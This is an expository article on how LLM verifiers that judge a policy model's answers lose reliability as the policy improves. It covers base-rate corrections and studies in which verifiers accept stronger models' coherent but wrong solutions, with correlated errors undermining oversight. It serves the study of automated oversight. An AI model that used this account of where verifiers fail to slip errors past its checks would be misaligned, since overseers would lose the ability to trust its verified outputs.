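# Label shift in verifier training as the judged policy's accuracy rises

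## Verifiers, base rates and label shift

A verifier is a model that judges whether another model's output for a question is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The model it judges is the policy, which many papers call the generator or solver. Developers use verifiers to choose among candidate answers when a system is in use and to supply part of the reward when they train a policy.

A verifier learns from a mix of correct and wrong outputs. When the policy improves, a larger share of its outputs is correct, and the remaining wrong ones may look different from the old wrong ones. The first change is called label shift, and a one-line formula corrects for it. The second change breaks the assumption behind that formula. In practice, the two tend to occur together. When Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a policy on grade-school maths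 problems, the share of successful outputs rose from 30.2% to 64.7% and the mix of failures also changed.

### Scoring verifiers and reasoning verifiers

The older kind of verifier outputs a number between 0 and 1. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They first trained a generator on the problems for two passes, then sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem and marked each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate language model for one pass over the marked solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, this verifier ranks 100 new solutions to a problem and the system returns the top one.

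The marking is a little crude, since it counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. The verifier may be crude too. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator. They suspected that the verifier was often "relying on relatively coarse heuristics" to sort a given generator's solutions. If so, those heuristics may not work on the next generator's solutions.

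The other kind of verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to work through a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled chains of reasoning. In one example, a solution overlooks the word "each" in a problem about streaming subscriptions. A scoring verifier gave it 0.999, and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015. A model wrote the training rationales by comparing each solution with a reference solution, and the researchers kept only those with correct verdicts. The finished verifier works without the reference.

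A third recipe uses reinforcement learning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses the same model as policy and verifier. The model samples answers to a question, each answer is labeled by comparing it with the reference answer, and the model earns a reward when its own verdict agrees with the label. Many other verifiers get no special training, and a developer just prompts a general-purpose language model to judge the answer.

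Every trained verifier learns from a set of outputs in which some proportion are correct. Cobbe and colleagues describe no rebalancing, so their proportion was presumably the generator's accuracy on the training problems, which was probably higher than on new problems because the generator had already been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues always balanced correct and wrong solutions in the data for their scoring verifiers. Either proportion may differ from that in the outputs the verifier later judges.

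### One verifier, two policies

The correct share, written c, is the fraction of a policy's outputs that are correct. It is the base rate, or prior, of the label "correct". A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of correct outputs that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the fraction of wrong outputs that it rejects. Instead of the TNR, many papers report the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the TNR.

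A user who sees only the verdicts needs different numbers. Acceptance precision is the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct; when papers such as Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, say "precision", this is what they mean. Rejection precision is the fraction of rejected outputs that are wrong. Both depend on the correct share:

acceptance precision = c × TPR ÷ [c × TPR + (1 − c) × (1 − TNR)]

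rejection precision = (1 − c) × TNR ÷ [(1 − c) × TNR + c × (1 − TPR)]

If a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 checks 1,000 outputs from a policy with c = 30%, it accepts 270 of the 300 correct outputs and rejects 30. It accepts 140 of the 700 wrong outputs and rejects 560. So 270 of its 410 acceptances (65.9%) and 560 of its 590 rejections (94.9%) are right.

When the same verifier judges 1,000 outputs from a policy with c = 90%, it accepts 810 of the 900 correct outputs and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so its acceptance precision is 97.6%. It rejects 90 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so its rejection precision is 47.1%. The verifier hasn't changed, but its acceptances are now very reliable and more than half of its rejections are mistaken.

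| Correct share | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance precision | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 30 | 140 | 560 | 65.9% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| 70% | 630 | 70 | 60 | 240 | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 20 | 80 | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| 98% | 882 | 98 | 4 | 16 | 99.5% | 14.0% |

The fall in rejection precision is hard to reverse by improving the verifier. At c = 90% and this TNR, the verifier correctly rejects only 80 outputs. To get back to 94.9% precision, it could wrongly reject only about four of the 900 correct outputs, so its TPR would have to rise from 0.90 to about 0.995.

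The bottom row is close to a case that researchers have measured. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented references in bibliographies, where perhaps 2% of entries are fabricated. At that rate, the best independent verifier has a precision of only about 16%, and the most aggressive tools raise more than 35 flags for every real fabrication. Varying the assumed rate of fabrication between 1% and 5% hardly changes the ranking of the tools, but it does change whether their flags are worth acting on.

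High acceptance precision can be just as misleading in the other direction. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, pooled eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a call to a randomly chosen judge accepts 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Such a call detects errors poorly, but with c = 90% the formula still gives an acceptance precision of 94.3%, mostly because the policy is usually right. With c = 30%, the same two rates would give 44.0%.

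A precision figure means little without the share of responses that are correct, and that share varies a good deal between test sets. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses two splits of one verifier benchmark, VerifyBench, where half of the responses are correct, and VerifyBench-Hard, where 29% are. With the same TPR and TNR, the verifier in the table would have an acceptance precision of 81.8% on a set like VerifyBench and 64.8% on one like VerifyBench-Hard. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their verifiers four correct and four wrong responses per problem where they could, and reported TPR and TNR, from which a reader can compute precision at any correct share.

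### Correcting a score for a new correct share

Scores have the same problem as verdicts, but there is a correction for scores. A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of correct outputs. For example, 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and the fraction of its outputs that are correct, weighting each bin by its size.

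A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give the example of one that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate. Similarly, a verifier that gave every output 0.3 would be calibrated for a policy that is correct 30% of the time (c = 30%). It would become badly miscalibrated as the policy improved, which is a simple case of the problem label shift causes for verifiers.

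The correction comes from Bayes' rule. Write f₁(s) for how often correct outputs receive the score s, and f₀(s) for how often wrong outputs do. Among all outputs, a fraction c × f₁(s) are correct with score s, and a fraction (1 − c) × f₀(s) are wrong with score s. The ratio of the two gives the odds that an output with score s is correct (odds are the probability divided by 1 minus the probability):

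odds of correct, given s = [c ÷ (1 − c)] × [f₁(s) ÷ f₀(s)]

The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which contains everything the score reveals about this particular output. The first bracket contains only the policy's track record. Suppose that the policy improves and that f₁ and f₀ stay as they were. Then only the first bracket moves, and

new odds = old odds × [c_new ÷ (1 − c_new)] ÷ [c_old ÷ (1 − c_old)]

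When c rises from 30% to 90%, the prior odds rise from 3/7 to 9, so every output's odds of being correct go up by a factor of 21. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 21, so the corrected score is 21/22, or 0.955. An old score of 0.3 becomes 0.9. The uncorrected score at which an output is as likely right as wrong drops from 0.5 to about 0.045. Without the correction, a verifier's scores are therefore far too low for the new policy. A developer who still sends everything below 0.5 to a human reviewer will mostly be sending correct answers that look a bit odd.

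Cieślak and Łubiński observed the correct share rise from 30.2% to 64.7%. If nothing else had changed, the factor would be about 4.2 and a score of 0.5 would become 0.81.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, credit this formula to Saerens and colleagues (2002), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives it in two lines. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it also holds for binned scores. That includes verifiers that give only a verdict, because a verdict is a score with two bins. In the worked example, the odds that an accepted output was correct were 270 to 140. Multiplying these odds by 21 gives 40.5 to 1, or a probability of 97.6%, which matches the table.

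The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, so it never changes the order of the outputs. A system that only picks the highest-scoring candidate for a question therefore picks the same one with or without the correction. The AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a random correct output above a random wrong one, also stays the same because it depends on f₁ and f₀ but not on c.

Second, c_old has to be the share of correct answers at which the scores are calibrated, which may not match any real policy. A scoring verifier trained on a balanced mix, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would have c_old = 50% if it were calibrated on that mix. For a policy with c = 30%, its score of 0.5 should be 0.3, so the verifier is too optimistic until the policy reaches 50% and too pessimistic after that. c_new has to come from a labelled sample or from an estimate based on the verifier's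 own outputs.

The formula also assumes that the old scores were calibrated, and Alexandari and colleagues stress that the outputs of modern neural networks often aren't. Large shifts make calibration errors more serious. Suppose a group of outputs scored 0.05 was really correct 2% of the time, or 10% of the time. The difference would hardly matter under the old policy. With a factor of 21, the right corrected score is 0.30 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, but the formula returns 0.525 in both.

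Some fields avoid the problem by keeping the base rate out of the score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes this practice in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether a voice belongs to a given person. Developers usually don't know the base rate when they train the system, so they train it to output the likelihood ratio, and whoever deploys it supplies the prior. Mathematically, a developer could do the same with a verifier of answers.

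### What has to stay the same

Label shift occurs when the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

The standard example of label shift is medical. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. They suspect that the true rate is higher still, because a classifier trained under an "obsolete prior" should underestimate the disease when it is uncertain. A verifier trained on a weaker policy underestimates a better policy's accuracy in the same way. The label shift assumption is plausible in the medical case because diseases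 cause symptoms, and an epidemic makes more people ill without changing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

That reason doesn't apply to a verifier. Its input is a question together with an output, and its label is whether the output is correct. Correctness doesn't cause the output, but is determined by the question and the output together. If the answer is 40, then "42" is wrong no matter which policy wrote it. The true labelling rule therefore never changes, so strictly speaking every change of policy is a covariate shift.

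Base rates matter because real verifiers can't always distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give every correct output 1 and every wrong output 0, and multiplying the odds by any factor would not change those scores. For an imperfect verifier, a calibrated score of 0.5 describes a group of outputs that it can't tell apart, half of them correct under the old policy. Under a new policy, a different proportion of that group is correct, even though each output is still either right or wrong.

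The label-shift assumption therefore has to be about the verifier's scores. Their distribution among correct outputs and their distribution among wrong outputs must each stay the same when the policy changes. If that holds, TPR and TNR stay fixed at every threshold, and the odds correction is exact.

This assumption is weaker than standard label shift, which requires the inputs under each label to keep their distribution. Lipton and colleagues prove that the outputs of any fixed classifier then keep their distribution under each label too, but the reverse need not hold. A new policy could write longer solutions in a different style and still satisfy the weaker assumption, as long as the distribution of the verifier's scores within each class stayed the same. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the general version of this idea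 generalized label shift and states it for a representation of the input instead of the input itself. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that a classifier built on such a representation then also keeps its output distribution for each label.

Because the assumption concerns scores, it can hold for one verifier and fail for another on the same pair of policies. A verifier that gives everything the same score satisfies it trivially, and so does a perfect verifier. For other verifiers, whether it holds depends on which mistakes the policy stopped making.

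An improvement that removed wrong outputs at random would satisfy the assumption. If we take the 1,000 outputs of the policy with c = 30% and keep all 300 correct ones and a random 33 of the 700 wrong ones, the correct share rises to about 90% and, apart from sampling noise, the score distribution within each class stays the same. Training has no particular reason to work like that. It removes the mistakes that can be corrected using its reward, and those may well be the ones that are also easiest for a verifier to catch. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found across fifteen models that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. The newly correct outputs may also score differently from the other correct ones, because they answer questions that the old policy got wrong.

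A failure of this kind is easy to miss because a rising correct share can raise acceptance precision even as the verifier gets worse at rejecting wrong outputs. Suppose that c goes from 30% to 90% and the example verifier's TNR falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so it accepts half of all wrong outputs instead of a fifth. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 810 correct ones and 50 wrong ones. Acceptance precision is 94.2%, a little below the 97.6% that the correction predicts but far above the 65.9% of the old policy, so anyone who tracked only precision would conclude that the verifier had improved.

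## Fifteen models judging one another: how errors change as generators improve

In the example above, the verifier's assumed TNR fell from 0.80 to 0.50 as the policy improved. Zhou and colleagues measured an even larger fall when they had fifteen language models judge one another's answers. Their study is the main evidence that as models improve, their wrong outputs become harder to recognise as well as rarer.

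### A grid of generators and verifiers

Fourteen of the fifteen models are open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The other is OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a generator, or policy, each model answered 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 maths problems from grade school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 logic and science questions. As a verifier, each model wrote out its reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. The verifiers were prompted general-purpose models, and none had been trained to judge on one particular generator's outputs, so a fall in TNR can't be explained simply by training on one generator and testing on another.

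Each generator answered every question 64 times, for about 4.3 million answers in total. An answer counts as correct if its final result matches the reference, regardless of the reasoning. A question's difficulty is its share of correct answers, averaged over all the generators. To test the verifiers, the researchers drew 8 of each generator's 64 answers to a question, half of them correct where possible, so that even very good and very bad generators supply some correct and some incorrect answers.

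A strong generator makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, while a weak one also fails easy questions. If verifiers found it harder to spot mistakes on hard questions, their TNR would be lower for strong generators even if every generator made the same kinds of mistake. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues computed TNR only on questions that every generator answered incorrectly at least once. For each question, they picked one wrong answer per generator at random, and they averaged the results of eight such draws, so every generator's TNR comes from the same questions with the same weights. They did the same for TPR with questions that every generator answered correctly at least once.

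The questions that remain for TNR are ones that even the best model sometimes gets wrong, so the TNR figures don't describe a whole test set. A mistake that a strong model makes once in 64 tries also counts as much as one that a weak model makes 60 times. The design is good for finding out whether errors differ between generators, but a developer can't use it to predict TNR in use.

### TPR barely moves and TNR collapses

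Verifiers usually accepted correct answers, whichever model generated them. The true positive rate (TPR) was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1.0 for the strongest generators. The true negative rate (TNR) fell sharply as generators got stronger, in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

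When a verifier accepts an output, the odds that the output is correct are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR ÷ (1 − TNR). Since TPR can't exceed 1, this ratio is at most 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and at most 1.2 for Qwen3-32B's. Suppose a developer measures the verifier on a policy whose errors resemble Llama's and later uses it on one that is correct 80% of the time. The prior odds are 4, so with a TPR of 1 the odds correction predicts that 92.6% of accepted outputs are correct. If the new policy's errors resemble Qwen3-32B's, the actual figure is 82.8%, barely above the 80% from accepting everything. Knowing the exact share of correct outputs would not help, because the mistake is in the likelihood ratio.

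The trend also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and for two other verification prompts, one of which had the verifier solve the problem before judging. It held for GPT-4o as verifier on 181 maths problems within a narrow band of difficulty. Two verifiers that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, showed the same decline, though it appeared shallower.

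A bigger verifier didn't solve the problem either, at least within this range of models. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B was smallest on strong generators' outputs. On the logic and science questions, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more than GPT-4o did.

### Wrong answers that hang together

Zhou and colleagues think that weak generators make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. They illustrate this with a problem about the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

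Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the probability of an odd sum to the other two probabilities and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out 13/18 itself. In its solution to the same problem, GPT-4o wrote that both numbers must be odd because there is only one even prime, which ignores the case where both people pick 2. The remaining steps were tidy and correct, but they led to the wrong answer, 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim in its own explanation and accepted the solution.

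A verifier that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong solution to it. In the broader results, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve the easiest maths problems nearly every time, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers (the average of TPR and TNR) differs by about 0.1.

To test the explanation on a larger scale, the researchers gave 98,782 wrong responses to GPT-4.1-mini, which was not one of the fifteen models. They told it that each response was wrong and asked three separate questions: whether the response contradicted itself, whether it contained a basic mistake in arithmetic or mathematical knowledge, and whether it gave a final answer at all. The prompts told it to judge nothing else. Wrong responses from stronger generators were less likely to have one of these surface errors.

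This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. If fluent, consistent writing hides mistakes from verifiers, it may also hide contradictions and arithmetic slips from GPT-4.1-mini, the language model that counts them. The count would then fall faster than the errors themselves. A missing final answer is much easier to check. The comparison also uses averages for whole generators, so it shows that surface errors and TNR decline together, but not that one causes the other.

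### Shared mistakes and wrong labels

TNR may also fall because models increasingly make the same mistakes as they get stronger. Verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare results, and a verifier that does only this accepts a wrong answer exactly when it makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors also become more similar as capability rises, even after a correction for chance agreement. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

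Qwen2.5-72B may therefore accept Qwen3-32B's errors partly because it would make them too, especially since the two models come from the same developer. The shared developer can't be the full explanation, because verifiers from other families show the same decline. It is harder to rule out that strong models in general make similar errors. The problem about primes is some evidence against this as a full explanation, since the verifier solved that problem correctly in one case and accepted a wrong solution in the other.

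How much a verifier from another developer would help depends on which explanation carries more weight. It should help with shared mistakes, and Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families works particularly well. It would help less with mistakes that any reader could miss in a coherent argument.

Wrong labels could also produce part of the fall in TNR. If a reference answer is wrong, or the checking software doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unusual format, a correct output is labelled wrong. A verifier that accepts it then appears to have missed an error. If 1% of correct outputs are mislabelled this way, the earlier verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, still has a measured TNR of about 0.80 at c = 30%, because only 3 of the 703 outputs labelled wrong per 1,000 are really correct. At c = 98%, about 10 of the 30 outputs labelled wrong are correct, and the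 measured TNR is 0.57.

Labelling errors of this kind are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by rechecking every maths answer that failed the first test, using other software and two language models. Rechecking catches correct answers in unusual formats, but not those rejected because the reference answer is wrong. Using the same questions for every generator doesn't help here, because nearly every generator will be marked wrong on a question with a wrong reference answer.

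Still, wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the fall in TNR. For them alone to lower it from 0.68 to 0.17, at least three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers labeled wrong would have to be correct.

### Frontier mathematics with expert graders

Human graders avoid much of this uncertainty about labels. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions, and kept 200 of these solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. They graded strictly, marking a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step was otherwise correct.

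Twenty-nine verifiers then judged the same steps. The table gives results for eight of these verifiers. A verifier rejects a solution if it rejects any step.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 76.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 79.8% |
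| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 16.5% |

The weak verifiers fail because they accept almost everything, which is also the only reason their TPR is higher than GPT-5's. The last column slightly overstates the verifiers' performance, since a verifier can reject a wrong solution because of a step that is correct. When the prompt asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 found it in only 62.7% of the wrong solutions.

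The collapse in TNR isn't inevitable, since a strong enough verifier, such as GPT-5, can still catch most of the errors of very strong generators. Extra reasoning also helps. The balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B (the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR) rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning effort to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort verdicts hardly improved on a single one.

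The results by generator mostly agree with those of Zhou and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models, as verifiers, caught its wrong steps more easily than those of the other two. As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. But a stronger generator's errors were not always harder to catch. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet as verifiers both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions.

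TPR also depended on the generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. So correct outputs can also differ between generators in ways that affect the verifier, which breaks the label-shift assumption.

Pandit and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification, because each of the three generators judged a larger fraction of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check. But this result is easy to achieve. A verifier that accepted every step would agree with the experts on the steps the generator got right, so the fraction it judged correctly would equal the fraction written correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

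Verifiers scored much higher on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with easier questions and weaker generators. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 there at finding the first wrong step, compared with 37.3 on the new problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on the new problems. Both the questions and the generators changed between the two tests, so these scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

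### Stronger verifiers in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full grid of fifteen models with the verifiers of 2026. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. Seven models graded university-level proofs written by five models (Gemini 3.0 Pro was in both groups), and the study compared their grades with those of human experts. The graders had more help than an ordinary verifier because they used marking rubrics that the experts had refined, but several still graded too generously. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

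Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7% and failed 32.3%. Even if Maverick passed every proof that the experts passed, it must have wrongly passed another 22.5% of all proofs. That is about 70% of the failing proofs, so its TNR was at most 0.30.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that humans had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap came almost entirely from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often, on average, than the frontier models. The two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. The study compared verifiers, so it doesn't show whether TNR still falls as generators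 improve.

They do show how verifiers miss errors. Sometimes gpt-oss-120B repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, much as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and passed the proof as complete. Naik and colleagues made use of this second behaviour with a prompt that tells the verifier to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With twelve such specialised prompts, the model found nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs, though the strictest single prompt found only 108. The researchers had tuned the prompts on those same proofs, so the result is a best case.

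One existing prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. A more balanced set of twelve calls, which accepts a proof if at least eight approve, raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the datasets. A low TNR on subtle errors therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the verifier. However, raising it requires new verdicts, since reweighting the old ones would not have the same effect.

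Even a verifier much stronger than the generator makes mistakes. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that the weaker gpt-oss wrote for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, so its precision was zero despite a TNR of 85%. Neither a majority vote over five judgements nor a reference solution in the prompt fixed this.

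*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a reason why repeated checks can fail. In its model, the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong output depends on the output. Suppose the average chance is 50%. If every wrong output has that same chance, only about 3% pass five checks in a row. If half of them always pass and the other half never do, 50% pass any number of checks. The paper cites Zhou and colleagues for the claim that stronger generators have more errors of the kind that always passes. It concludes that developers have to measure false acceptances on the generator's own errors, because a verifier may do very well on errors from other sources.

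### Easy questions, hard questions

TNR can also fall without any change in the errors themselves. As a policy improves, it may stop failing easy questions sooner than hard ones, so hard questions account for a larger share of its remaining errors. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions. Before training, it gets 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, and afterward 98% and 50%. Both before and after training, the verifier rejects 90% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones.

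| | Wrong, easy | Wrong, hard | Wrong answers rejected | Overall TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 800 | 360 + 400 = 760 of 1,200 | 0.63 |
| After | 20 | 500 | 18 + 250 = 268 of 520 | 0.52 |

Overall TNR drops from 0.63 to 0.52, although the verifier is as good as before at each difficulty level. The share of errors from easy questions falls from a third to about 4%.

This breaks the label-shift assumption for the questions as a whole, but not within each group. A developer who can tell easy questions from hard ones can apply the odds correction to each group separately, using that group's share of correct answers. The result is exact as long as score distributions within the group stay the same. Splitting the questions doesn't help if the kinds of errors change.

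Strong models' errors do concentrate in particular subjects. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. The example also assumes that verifiers are worse at catching errors on hard questions, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by difficulty, TNR showed no clear relation to difficulty for their ordinary verifiers. They pooled all generators, which if anything should have made TNR fall as difficulty rose, because wrong answers to easy questions come mostly from weak generators, whose errors are easier to catch.

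Their two thinking-mode verifiers differed from the others, as both rejected more wrong answers as questions got easier, in all three subject areas. So the example is more realistic for verifiers that reason at length, which also did best on the olympiad proofs. The example can't explain the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, since Zhou and colleagues compared all generators on the same questions.

For correct answers, the effect of difficulty is much better established. Verifiers of every kind accepted fewer correct answers as questions got harder. When a verifier can't solve a question, it may reject a correct answer because that answer differs from its own wrong one. In one problem, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected a smaller model's correct answer of 1/3. On the hard questions, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier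 rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest.

With those rates, overall TPR in the invented example falls from 0.87 to 0.83, because hard questions now account for 34% of the correct answers instead of 25%. The verifier can therefore reject a larger share of a better policy's correct answers, even though TPR rises slightly with generator strength when the questions stay the same.

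### Different models and one policy in training

All of these results compare different models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in size, developer, training data and writing style, and any of these could affect how convincing their mistakes look. Two checkpoints of one policy have far more in common. Training also rewards particular behaviors, so it could remove obvious errors faster or slower than moving from one model to another does. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, while a verifier in training judges outputs that keep changing. Measurements within a single training run, like that of Cieślak and Łubiński, show more directly how errors change as a policy improves.

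Models of different sizes from one family are more like checkpoints, but the results for them are less uniform. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to verify answers from Gemma 2 generators with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The verifier's balanced accuracy was highest on the smallest model's answers for easy maths problems, on the middle one's for medium problems and on the largest one's for hard problems. A better generator therefore doesn't always lower the verifier's balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy also includes TPR, so the largest model's errors on hard problems weren't necessarily easier to catch.

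## Resampling and second attempts: what a verifier adds as accuracy rises

The effect of a lower TNR depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. One common use is resampling, where the policy keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. Another method uses less compute by giving the policy one more try at each rejected question and returning the second answer unchecked. Both tend to improve accuracy less once the policy is already accurate, and unchecked second attempts can even lower it.

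### The gain from resampling

Resampling returns an accepted answer, so with unlimited attempts its accuracy should equal the acceptance precision. Lu and colleagues therefore define verifier gain as acceptance precision minus the policy's accuracy. They prefer this measure to the verifier's own accuracy, which can mislead. A verifier that accepts everything from a policy with c = 90% is right 90% of the time but has a gain of zero.

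Their study covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, from competition maths and Sudoku to common sense and factual knowledge. To check verifier gain against real resampling, they paired twelve of the models in all 144 combinations of policy and verifier. The policy had up to ten attempts at each question, and the last one counted if the verifier rejected them all. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect from a formula that assumes unlimited attempts. The correlation shows that the formula ranks the pairs well, but not that it gets the size of the improvement right. Because the twelve models had at most 14 billion parameters, the check is weaker evidence about very accurate policies.

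Putting the formula for acceptance precision into the definition gives

gain = c × (1 − c) × (TPR − FPR) ÷ [c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR]

The gain is zero at c = 0, where there are no correct answers to find, and at c = 1, where there are no errors to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives c² × TPR = (1 − c)² × FPR, so the gain peaks at

c = √FPR ÷ (√TPR + √FPR)

For the verifier in the earlier examples, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, the peak is at c = 32%.

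| Correct share | Acceptance precision | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.9% | 35.9 | 51% |
| 50% | 81.8% | 31.8 | 64% |
| 70% | 91.3% | 21.3 | 71% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 7.6 | 76% |
| 98% | 99.5% | 1.5 | 77% |

The last column divides the gain by the policy's error rate. This ratio rises all the way down the table, so the gain shrinks only because fewer errors are left to remove.

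For any verifier whose TPR exceeds its FPR, the peak lies below c = 50%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that verification helped weak-to-medium generators most. In their data, though, the falling TNR has an effect in the same direction as the formula, so we can't tell from the peak alone which of the two matters more.

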